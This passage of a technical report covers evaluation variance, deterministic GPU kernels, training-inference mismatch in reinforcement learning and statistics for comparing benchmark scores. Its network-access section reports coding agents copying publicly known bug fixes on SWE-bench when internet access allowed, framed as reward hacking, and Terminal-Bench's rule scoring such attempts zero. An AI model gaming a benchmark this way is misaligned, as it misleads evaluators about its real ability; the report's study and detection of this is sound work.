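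The two attempts diverged before the model had run a command, so the container can't have caused the first difference. With greedy decoding, the likely cause is rounding on the server, perhaps because the batch size changed. The container could still have added differences later. Researchers could measure its contribution by repeating the experiment on a batch-invariant server and seeing how much variation remained.

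These results also help in judging Anthropic's SWE-bench figure. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 attempts corresponds to about 0.7 points over the 2,270 attempts Anthropic made at each memory level. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. If Claude varies about as much as the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the gain of 1.54 points could be due to chance. But Anthropic reports that scores rose consistently as memory increased, which makes a real effect more likely.

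### Network access

Internet access is another setting that can change a score, partly because websites change. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw write that YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Saving an exact copy of the container doesn't prevent this, because the change happens outside it.

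With internet access, an agent may also find the answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are often public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes tests by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. They compared Cursor's standard setup with a strict one that removed each project's history and blocked the internet, except for approved package sources. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% under the strict setup, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

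An AI reviewer read the 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 and classified 63% of the successful ones as copies of a known fix. Those copies account for about 55 points of the 87.1% score, but closing off the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently solve many of those problems by itself but copied the answer when it was available.

The setting can also reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the standard setup (79.2% to 76.3%) but lower in the strict setup (71.6% to 76.1%).

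The size of the effect depends on more than the network. Jain reports that the strict setup lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than 1 point. Gupta and colleagues kept the internet off throughout and removed only each project's later history, and the same model's score fell by 6.9 points. They used a different harness and prompts, and Jain notes that prompts affect how often agents look for a known fix.

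Programmers ordinarily look things up as they work, so blocking the internet is not always the right answer. Terminal-Bench has kept access open and changed the scoring. Under its *leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt that uses a solution found online scores 0, and an AI judge reviews every passing attempt in a submission.

### Three revisions of Terminal-Bench

In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight had too few resources, nine relied on something outside the container that had since changed, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a query in the PostgreSQL database language, but its tests required a different language.

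Most of the agents the maintainers retested did better on the new version. The largest gain, 12.1%, was for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Because the revision mixed several kinds of repair, the gain doesn't show how much the resources mattered. Scores on 2.0 and 2.1 can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench replaced the task set with 74 harder tasks, and the best model solved about 34% of them. The harness now gives the agent its time limit, so the agent can plan around it. The tests run in a separate container, which receives the agent's output files. Harbor saves those files, so the maintainers can correct a faulty test and regrade old attempts without rerunning the agent.

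Terminal-Bench's maintainers had planned to adjust the time limits after version 3.0, and in 4.0 they reset time, CPU and memory together using Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looked for a reasonable setting that wouldn't affect the scores. Every task in 4.0 has an eight-hour time limit. The revision also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two because all of the latest models solved them every time.

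The eight-hour limit is generous, so the benchmark now mostly measures whether an agent can finish a task, and much less whether it can finish quickly. The leading models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The limit can still affect models that work more slowly or write more, so the maintainers may have to check it again as new models appear.

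Users can now tell from the version number what to do with their old results. Adding or rewording tasks, or changing the resource settings, leads to a new major version, such as 5.0.0, and requires fresh runs. A change to 4.1.0 would mean that only the tests had changed, so regrading the saved files would be enough. A change to 4.0.1 would affect only things like the documentation, so the old scores would still count.

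The version number identifies the tasks and their recommended resources, but Harbor lets users override the CPU and memory figures when they start a run and choose how strictly to enforce them. Two scores on version 4.0.0 can therefore come from different test machines. To compare them, a reader also needs to know which provider ran the containers, what limits applied and how the researchers scored crashed attempts.

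## Making runs agree, and what it costs

Matching the limits of two test machines mostly requires choosing settings and keeping good records. Making two runs do exactly the same arithmetic is harder, because the fastest kernels often give results that vary between runs. Making runs agree therefore usually takes more time, memory or both.

### Settings for training

No single switch makes training repeatable. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the library's own guide, describes several settings that each deal with part of the problem.

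| Setting | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seeds | Algorithmic variance | All implementation-level variance |
| Seeded data-loading processes and a fixed order of batches | Changes in the training data between runs | Rounding differences |
| No speed trials | Changes of convolution kernel between runs | Nondeterminism inside the chosen kernel |
| Deterministic kernels | Atomic additions and other timing effects in PyTorch's own operations | Differences between machines and versions |
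| Same GPU type, GPU count, drivers and libraries | Most configuration dependence | Nondeterminism, and changes in the order of gradient sums after a restart |

One command seeds PyTorch's random number generators on the CPU and the GPU. Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own generators, which need separate seeds, and some programs create extra NumPy generators that the usual NumPy seed doesn't affect. The data-loading processes need seeds too, because they often apply random distortions to the training images.

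Users can easily confuse turning off speed trials with turning on deterministic kernels. With the trials off, cuDNN picks the same convolution routine every time, but that routine may itself be nondeterministic. A broader PyTorch setting replaces nondeterministic routines with deterministic ones where it can and stops the program with an error where it can't. Users can ask for warnings instead of errors, but then the fast attention routines print one warning and still run nondeterministically.

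PyTorch chooses among four implementations of attention while the program runs. All four give repeatable results in the forward pass, but by default three don't in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The deterministic setting switches one of the three to a repeatable version, stops another from splitting its sums, and disables the third. Turning the setting on can therefore change which implementation runs, and PyTorch doesn't guarantee that any two give bitwise identical results. A deterministic run may perform a different calculation from the earlier run an engineer wanted to reproduce.

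None of these settings guarantees the same result on another machine or with another release of PyTorch.

### Why the reported costs differ so much

Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown from deterministic cuDNN routines at about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues report overheads of up to 746%. They compared GPU computing time in deterministic mode with that in normal training for ten widely used image classifiers. They also tested a six-layer network with different filter sizes, which set how large a patch of the image a convolution processes at a time.

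| GPU | Widely used networks | Six-layer network, 1×1 to 7×7 filters |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 1.01 to 2.11 times as long | 2.84 to 7.46 times as long |
| V100 | 1.01 to 1.85 | 1.29 to 2.41 |
| T4 | 1.01 to 1.96 | 1.17 to 1.96 |

The 746% that the paper calls an overhead is total training time as a percentage of normal training time, since a network that hardly slowed down is listed at 101% on the same scale. The worst case therefore took about 7.5 times as long as normal training, not 8.5 times.

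In normal mode, the library can use its fastest kernel for each operation. Deterministic mode limits it to kernels that give the same result every time, and how much slower these are depends on the operation and the card. Larger filters increased the slowdown on every card, and the P100, the oldest of the three, slowed down the most. Filter size doesn't fully explain the slowdown, though. On the P100, the six-layer network took 2.84 times as long in deterministic mode as in normal mode even with 1×1 filters, while the least affected standard network took only 1.01 times as long.

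The 746% figure thus comes from an unfavourable filter size on a card from 2016, and it covers only the time the GPU spends computing. A training job that often waits for data would slow down by a smaller percentage, because deterministic kernels don't lengthen the wait.

For language models, determinism slows the backward pass of attention the most. Many groups of threads contribute to each gradient, and a deterministic kernel makes them add their contributions in a fixed order, so some groups have to wait. *DASH* reports that this reduces the throughput of FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for its successor, FlashAttention-4.

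A 37.9% drop in throughput means that the operation takes 1 / (1 − 0.379), or 1.61, times as long. The whole training step slows down by less:

time for the step = 1 + *f* × (*r* − 1),

where *f* is the operation's normal share of the step and *r* is how many times as long it takes in deterministic mode. If the backward pass of attention takes a fifth of the step, the step takes 1 + 0.2 × 0.61, or 1.12, times as long. That is close to the penalty that Summers and Dinneen found for a small image classifier, although the operations are quite different.

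Better scheduling can recover some of the lost speed. *DASH* changes the order in which thread groups work through the text, so that more of them have a contribution ready when their turn comes. This made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA's H800. Some other implementations avoid the waiting by recalculating certain values, which Thinking Machines Lab says takes 40% more arithmetic.

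### Batch-invariant kernels

Runs of a trained model disagree mainly because the order of addition changes with the load on the server. Thinking Machines Lab built batch-invariant kernels for the three operations that involve sums. These kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make consistent between runs. The kernel always computes each token's whole sum on one core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. This wastes little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

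For matrix multiplication, the engineers compile one version of the kernel and use it for every batch, so the tile size, tensor-core instruction and order of addition stay the same. The kernel never uses split-K. It runs about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, and the slowdown is greatest for very small batches, where a large instruction operates mostly on padding.

Attention is harder because the kernel has to split its long sums, and the split must not depend on the server's load. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 cached tokens into four groups of 250, or into two groups of 500 when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size instead of the number of groups. With a group size of 256, it splits the same tokens into three groups of 256 followed by one of 232, however busy the server is.

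The server also has to put new tokens into the cache before attention begins, so that the kernel doesn't group cached and new tokens separately.

To measure how much determinism slows inference, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42, or 1.6 times the ordinary time. The lab had made little effort to optimise the kernels, so these figures are a poor guide to the speed of later versions.

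The method soon spread to the main serving programs. vLLM has a beta mode for it, and LMSYS built one for SGLang within weeks, using the lab's kernels.

### More precise arithmetic

Another approach is to reduce rounding error without controlling the order of addition. Running everything in FP32 makes most answers agree, but according to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

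An alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and does the arithmetic in FP32. It converts the weights to FP32 one layer at a time, as the model reaches each layer, so it never holds a full FP32 copy of the model. Converting a BF16 number to FP32 adds no error, and every machine starts from the same stored weights.

LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. In tests with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The arithmetic still runs in FP32, so there is no reason to expect LayerCast to recover much of the lost time. Differences are rare but still possible because the order of addition can change, whereas a batch-invariant kernel completely removes one cause of them.

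Du and colleagues use FP32 only where it is likely to matter. At each token, their program checks the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is below 0.001, it uses FP32 to recalculate the model's last layer, which turns the internal state into logits. This recalculation happened at roughly 1% of tokens.

BF16 rounds so coarsely that such near-ties often become exact ties. The researchers compared TinyLlama-1.1B's BF16 and FP16 answers to 100 mathematics problems, and the two answers differed on 59. In 30 of those cases, the top two tokens had the same BF16 logit at the point where the answers diverged. The table shows how many answers were identical in the two formats on that test and on two sets of programming problems.

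| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 41% | 36% | 30% | none |
| Last layer in FP32 at near-ties | 63% | 61% | 55% | under 4% more time |
| Last layer in FP32 at every token | 60% | 56% | 54% | about 2.5 times the time |
| All arithmetic in FP32 | 88% | 88% | 89% | about twice the memory |

Recalculating at every token takes far more computation than recalculating selectively and works slightly worse. The runs already agree on most tokens, and changing the logits for those tokens can create new differences. On the mathematics problems, the selective method was triggered in 30 of the 59 diverging answers and fixed 22 of them. In the other 29, the gap was too large to trigger it.

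The gain depends heavily on the model and the GPU. On one type of GPU, it was 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B but only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B. On two other types, it was 14 and 20 points for Qwen. Accuracy did not fall significantly.

Batching is a more serious limit. In a separate test, the gain fell from 17 points with one request at a time to zero with eight. In their abstract, Du and colleagues attribute this to errors from earlier layers, which a more precise last layer can't undo. But the method works when the format changes, and they found that changing the format moved the internal state about as far as changing the batch size did (1.1% against 1.3%). They also suggest that batching produces a new version of the calculation, so that recalculating adds differences instead of removing them. There isn't much direct evidence for either explanation.

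The main experiment also compares two number formats rather than two server loads. Selective recalculation is therefore a low-overhead option for someone who runs one request at a time and can't control the format, but it isn't a tested substitute for batch-invariant kernels.

### Different numbers and types of GPU

Batch-invariant kernels don't make a model agree with itself when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues solve this with kernels that always add in the same tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts. The kernels compute

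((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

One GPU can do all of this. With two GPUs, each computes one of the large brackets, and they add the two results. With four, each computes one of the small brackets. The brackets stay in the same places, so the rounding is the same in every case. Zhang and colleagues built these kernels into vLLM and got bit-for-bit identical results for every number of GPUs they tested.

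Making runs agree across different types of GPU is harder. One solution, described earlier, is to do all the arithmetic with a single standard operation. A simpler one is to keep the GPU type fixed. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service in which each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version, the exact software image and the seed. Anyone checking an answer has to use the same type of GPU.

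### When one program samples and another learns

Small differences between machines' results can also change what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the better answers more probable. Writing the answers takes a long time, so most systems use a fast serving program such as vLLM (the sampler) to write them and a different program (the trainer) to calculate the updates.

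The usual reinforcement learning method assumes that the answers come from the model that the trainer is updating. But the sampler and the trainer use different kernels, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, credit Yao and colleagues with reporting this in 2025 for vLLM and FSDP, a common training library. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the mismatch by recomputing each sampled token's log-probability in the trainer and comparing it with the sampler's.

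The standard correction weights each sampled token by the importance ratio, which is the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the trainer gives token A a probability of 60% while the sampler gives it 50%. In 100 samples from the sampler, A and B each appear about 50 times. Counting each A as 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and each B as 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 brings the totals to about 60 and 40, which is what sampling from the trainer would give.

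The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become extreme. If every token had a ratio of 1.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a ratio of 2.7, and one of 10,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 22,000. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but a few answers can still dominate an update. Yao and colleagues therefore corrected each token separately and capped the ratio. The cap keeps the updates steady but leaves some of the error. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting single tokens also ignores the probability of having reached that point in the text.

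That paper also separates the mismatch from the ordinary movement of the weights during training:

trainer now / sampler = (trainer now / trainer at sampling time) × (trainer at sampling time / sampler).

Standard methods already limit the ratio between the trainer's current probabilities and its probabilities at sampling time. The ratio between the trainer's probabilities at sampling time and the sampler's would be exactly 1 if the two programs did the same arithmetic.

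Thinking Machines Lab tested how numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer affect training. It trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the KL divergence between the two programs spiked. When the lab corrected for the differences with importance ratios, the divergence stayed near 0.001 and training went smoothly. In the last run, the lab made the arithmetic in the two programs bitwise identical. The divergence was exactly zero, and training went smoothly without a correction.

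With one run of each kind, this is good evidence that exact agreement can work but weak evidence about how often uncorrected training collapses. Both exact agreement and the importance ratio succeeded, so the runs give no reason to prefer exact agreement. Zhang, Ding and colleagues do report that a model trained with their tree-based kernels, which also brought the divergence to zero, earned higher rewards than with ordinary kernels or batch-invariant kernels alone. Batch-invariant kernels don't produce exact agreement by themselves when the sampler splits its sums across several GPUs and the trainer doesn't.

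In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose the much simpler change of running both programs in FP16 instead of BF16. FP16 rounds more finely, so the two programs agree much more closely. Qi and colleagues report more stable training and better results with several algorithms and model families, including a 14-billion-weight model and a mixture-of-experts model.

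They object to importance ratios because existing versions need an extra forward pass, which they say adds about 25% to the compute used in training. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the extra pass makes up a quarter of the new total but increases compute by a third. They also object that a correction tunes the model for the trainer's arithmetic, while users will run it with the serving program's arithmetic.

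One drawback of FP16 is that many gradients are smaller than its smallest normal number, about 0.00006. Training programs therefore multiply the loss by a large number, which enlarges all the gradients, and then divide the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. If a gradient becomes too large for the format, the program reduces the multiplier. When training uses many GPUs, all of them have to check for gradients that are too large before each update.

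The benefit seems to come from training rather than from better answers in FP16. When Qi and colleagues tested an already trained 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, it scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

Later work casts doubt on whether any single remedy is enough. Many systems run the sampler in eight-bit arithmetic to save time, so it can't match the trainer. Others let the sampler keep old weights while the trainer updates its own. Li and colleagues compared these situations by training Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps. The model's accuracy was 8.2% before training, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards.

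| Correction | Eight-bit sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary BF16 sampler with current weights | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Score centring subtracts the average push that the sampler's possible tokens give the weights at each point in a text. This average would be zero if the sampler and trainer agreed, so whatever is subtracted comes from their disagreement.

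The test used only 64 puzzles, so gaps of a few points could be chance, but the difference between the two columns is much too large for that. Li and colleagues' explanation is that rounding differences stay about the same size throughout training, while the error from old weights grows. Each distorted update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which distorts the next update more. More precise arithmetic can't fix that, so the sampler eventually needs fresh weights.

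The bottom row is also relevant to the argument about BF16, because Li and colleagues treat an ordinary BF16 sampler as their standard of good training, and the model learned well with it. But 40 steps may be too few for ordinary rounding differences to do damage, since the uncorrected run in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment had its large spike in loss at about step 318.

Some mismatches come from what the sampler passes to the trainer, not from rounding. If the sampler uses top-p but reports the probabilities from before that step, the ratio is wrong. If it passes text instead of tokens, the trainer may tokenize the text differently. Both problems are easy to fix, so engineers should check for them before replacing any kernels.

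### Repeatable is not the same as typical

A deterministic run always gives the same result, but that result may be unusual. If Summers and Dinneen had trained one of their sets of 100 networks deterministically, anyone who repeated one of the runs on the same setup would get exactly the same accuracy, even if it was the worst of the hundred. The repeat would confirm that the original accuracy was reported correctly, but it would not show what accuracy other seeds would give.

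Determinism doesn't make a comparison of two training recipes much fairer either. In a deep network, even a one-bit change is enough to alter the course of training. A change of recipe is far larger, so the new run is effectively another random draw, even with the same seed. Repeating both runs will give the same gap every time, but that gap may still be due to luck.

Determinism is most useful for debugging. If an engineer rewrites the code that loads the data, and the training loss still matches the old version to the last bit after 100 steps, the rewrite almost certainly changed nothing that matters in those steps. If the loss normally varies from run to run, that variation can mask a small mistake. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of loosening a failing test until it passes, because the discrepancy may be a real fault.

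Auditing is the other strong reason to make runs agree. In the service that Alves and colleagues describe, an outsider can rerun a disputed request and check whether the bytes match, without having to decide how similar two answers should be. One honest copy is enough to detect a false answer. They say the running cost stays close to ordinary inference because reruns happen only in a dispute, but any slowdown from deterministic kernels applies to every request.

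Averaging several runs is more useful than making runs agree for finding out how good a model or method usually is. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when resources allow, and FP32 when reporting a single greedy run. At the speeds in Thinking Machines Lab's test, eight ordinary runs take about as long as five batch-invariant ones (208 seconds against 210). If the runs vary independently, the average of eight has about a fifth less noise than the average of five.

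Researchers can also reduce the variation itself. Summers and Dinneen partly reduced it by combining the predictions of several models without lengthening training, and by averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of each test image.

A team that needs both a typical result and an exact record can run several seeds with deterministic kernels and publish every score. The deterministic kernels make every run slower, so this is worth doing only if someone is going to compare results bit for bit.

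## How to compare two results when configuration matters

Pham and colleagues show that implementation-level variance can reverse a conclusion about which of two image classifiers is more accurate. In their example, a researcher proposes ResNet38 as an improvement on ResNet56 and trains each network once. Over 16 identical fixed-seed runs of each network, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so the researcher could get those two runs and report a 1-point gain, even though ResNet38 is 0.9 points worse on average.

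That is the most misleading of the 256 possible pairs of runs. Pham and colleagues also report an effect size of 1.7, meaning the gap between the averages is 1.7 times the standard deviation of a single run. That standard deviation is therefore about 0.53 points, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.53, or 0.75 points. If the scores are normally distributed, ResNet38 would score higher in about 12% of single-run comparisons.

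With 16 runs each, a gap of 0.9 points would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). But all the runs used the same 2,500 test images and one type of GPU, so the gap might differ on other images or another type of GPU.

### Three parts of the uncertainty

The difference between two scores is uncertain for at least three reasons:

- Another set of equally suitable test questions would give a different gap.
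- A model's score changes from run to run under one configuration. The standard deviation of these scores is σ.
- A model's average may depend on the configuration. Even with unlimited runs, it might average 70% on one machine and 72% on another. The standard deviation of these long-run averages is τ.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set in order to calculate the uncertainty from choosing them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this uncertainty data noise, and calls the variation between repeated answers to the same question prediction noise. Neither paper's formulas have a separate term for runtime configuration.

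Not every claim involves all three. If an engineer wants to know whether a new kernel changed a model's score on one particular test, the questions and both configurations are fixed, so only σ matters. A claim that one model is better at programming than another has to hold for other problems and other machines too.

### The standard error of a difference

Suppose two laboratories test one model each on the same items. Each laboratory uses its own configuration and runs the test *k* times. Averaging the runs divides the variance between repeats by *k*, but every run shares the same configuration, so the variance of the average is σ²/*k* + τ². Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances:

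standard error of the difference = √(2(σ²/*k* + τ²)).

The formula assumes that both models have the same σ and τ, that the runs are independent, and that the two configurations are independent draws from the range the claim should cover. It does not account for the choice of test items, so it applies only to those items.

Take a σ of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents, and a true gap of 2 points. If configuration has no effect (τ = 0), one run each gives a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, which is larger than the gap. The usual test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. Its power is the chance that it detects a real difference, and the number of runs that gives 80% power is

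*k* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / gap² = 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 ≈ 8.8,

or about nine runs of each model. Researchers who have to estimate σ from the same runs need about ten.

Now let τ be 1 point. The table compares the two cases.

| Runs of each model | Standard error, τ = 0 | Power, τ = 0 | Standard error, τ = 1 | Power, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 16% | 2.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 47% | 1.8 | 20% |
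| 9 | 0.7 | 81% | 1.6 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.2 | over 99% | 1.4 | 29% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 1.4 | 29% |

When τ is 1 point, the standard error can't fall below √2 × 1, or about 1.4 points, however many times the laboratories repeat their tests. Even with unlimited runs, they would fail to detect the 2-point gap about 70% of the time.

Repeats can make a false conclusion more likely if the researchers leave out τ. With nine runs per model, they would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points from the spread of the repeats and call any gap above 1.4 points significant. The actual standard error is 1.6 points, so two equally good models would differ by more than that 38% of the time. With 100 runs per model, the researchers would find a significant difference between equally good models 77% of the time.

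Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the same floor in another form. If several runs share a fixed choice, their scores are correlated, and the variance of their average is

*V*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × ρ*V*,

where *V* is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs. As *k* grows, this approaches ρ*V* instead of zero. In the example, *V* is 1.5² + 1², or 3.25, and ρ is 1/3.25, so ρ*V* is 1, which is τ². The fixed choice in their study was a set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that engineers tune before the final training runs), but the algebra is the same for a fixed machine.

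The extreme case is a fully repeatable test, such as greedy decoding on a server that always does the same arithmetic. Here σ is zero, so repeating the test adds no information, and τ accounts for all variation across configurations, such as the variation Yuan and colleagues found.

To estimate τ, researchers can run one model *k* times under each of several configurations. The variance of the configuration averages is τ² + σ²/*k*, so subtracting σ²/*k* gives an estimate of τ². A handful of configurations is not enough, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large.

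### What matched configurations cancel

Testing both models under the same configuration removes from the comparison any effect the configuration has equally on both. If a tight memory limit lowers each model's accuracy by 3 points, the gap between them stays the same, but if it lowers one model's accuracy by 5 points and the other's by 1, the gap changes by 4 points.

To include this in the formula, let *r* be the correlation between the configuration's effects on the two models. The standard error becomes

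√(2(σ²/*k* + τ²(1 − *r*))).

Matching the configuration removes the configuration term when *r* is 1, but is no better than letting each laboratory choose its own when *r* is 0. With τ = 1 and *r* = 0.75, matching lowers the floor from 1.4 points to 0.7.

The value of *r* depends on how the configuration affects the score. A cap on answer length tends to lower every model's score, so using the same cap for both models should help. But rounding changes tokens where the top candidates are nearly tied, and these near-ties occur at different places in each model's answers. Running both models on the same GPU doesn't make these changes cancel, so *r* is probably close to zero for rounding.

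Resource limits in agentic tests can affect two models very differently. When Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 gained 11.9 points and GPT-5.2-codex gained 4.9. Both models had the same limits in each comparison, yet the gap between them changed by 7 points. Part of that change may be noise, but a comparison under matched limits supports claims only about those limits.

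### One configuration or several

Researchers with a fixed number of runs have to choose between repeating one configuration and trying others. The table compares four ways to use nine runs of each model, with σ = 1.5, τ = 1 and *r* = 0.75. The standard error is for the average gap across configurations.

| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Each model always runs under its own configuration | 1.58 |
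| Both models always run under one shared configuration | 1.00 |
| Every run has a new configuration | 0.85 |
| Both models run once under each of nine configurations | 0.75 |

Running both models under every configuration gives the smallest error in the comparison because it cancels the configuration effects that the models share and averages the rest. A few repeats under each configuration would also show whether the models' ranking changes from one configuration to another.

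Fixing one configuration is still right for some questions. A company that will run the model on one type of server can test it there, and the standard error for that server is only 0.7 points because the configuration is no longer a random draw. Finding a bug also requires keeping everything else the same. For public coding benchmarks, Anthropic suggests running the tests at several times and on several days, which averages over server traffic without new hardware.

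Bouthillier and colleagues tested how much randomising helps in training on five tasks, including image classification and judging the relationship between two sentences. For each source of variation, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance in scores, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much.

They then compared faster ways of estimating a method's average performance with an ideal one. The ideal one repeats everything for each run, including the hyperparameter search, while the faster ones keep the same hyperparameters across runs. When only the initial weights varied, the average of 100 faster runs was no more precise than the average of two ideal runs. When everything except the hyperparameters varied, it was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. The faster approach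 took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal one.

These results support varying more than the initial weights, but they don't measure the effect of runtime configuration. Bouthillier and colleagues noticed that results differed across GPU models and PyTorch versions, so they kept the hardware type and software versions fixed, which let them study the other sources of variation separately.

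Trying several machines is useful mainly when τ may be large. If configuration changes only the rounding, a new machine may do little more than produce another random draw, which a new seed does with less effort. But resource limits, output caps and faults in hosting software can shift the average, and running more seeds would not reveal that shift.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated different rules for deciding which of two methods is better. They counted an improvement as meaningful if the new method would beat the old one in at least 75% of paired runs.

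| Rule | False alarms | Meaningful improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, with a minimum gap | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, with the same minimum gap | under 5% | about 90% |
| Statistical test of how often one method beats the other | about 5% | about 30% |

The minimum gap for counting one result as better than another was set at about two standard deviations, to match typical published improvements. Averaging 50 runs missed more improvements than using one run because the minimum gap stayed the same even though the averages were far more precise.

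For normally distributed scores, the 75% standard corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ, or 1.4 points when σ is 1.5. One weakness is that σ usually shrinks as the test set grows, so the same improvement could fail the standard on a small test set and pass on a large one. Researchers who care about a gain of a particular size should also report the gap and its interval.

### Pairing results by item

Two models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong. Comparing their results question by question therefore gives a smaller margin of error for the difference in accuracy than comparing only their overall scores.

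Suppose two models each solve about 60% of 500 tasks in one run. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 3.1 points. If the models' results differ on only 100 tasks, the paired standard error is about √100 / 500, or 2.0 points. The paired calculation requires both models' results on every task, but no extra runs.

Pairing helps most when researchers also average several answers to each question. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Comparing overall scores from one run requires a gap of about 11 points for significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

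Averaging is effective because, in most of the tests Wang examined, variation between repeated answers added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Averaging each run's results over five successive checkpoints raised the gap between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

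Neither technique removes the uncertainty from the choice of items. If one model's advantage varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, a sample of 500 tasks contributes 20/√500, or 0.9 points. With nine runs and no configuration effect, the standard error of 0.7 from the earlier example would become

√(0.7² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.1 points.

The 2-point gap would then be good evidence about those 500 tasks but not quite significant as a claim about similar ones.

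Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. With no variation between answers, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / gap²,

where ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and finds that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap with 80% power. That example contains an arithmetic slip. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12, or 1/12. The corrected answer is about 730 questions.

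Lowering the temperature makes scores repeatable but not more precise. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the score on one answer per question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from randomness in the answers and 1/12 from the choice of questions. Averaging many answers per question removes the 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the whole 1/4 comes from the choice of questions and repetition can't reduce it.

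Marks on individual questions also give a much better estimate of σ than overall scores do. Wang simulates five runs of a 100-question test on which every answer is a coin flip. Estimating the variance between runs from the five overall scores gives an error about 22 times as large as estimating it from how often each question's mark changes.

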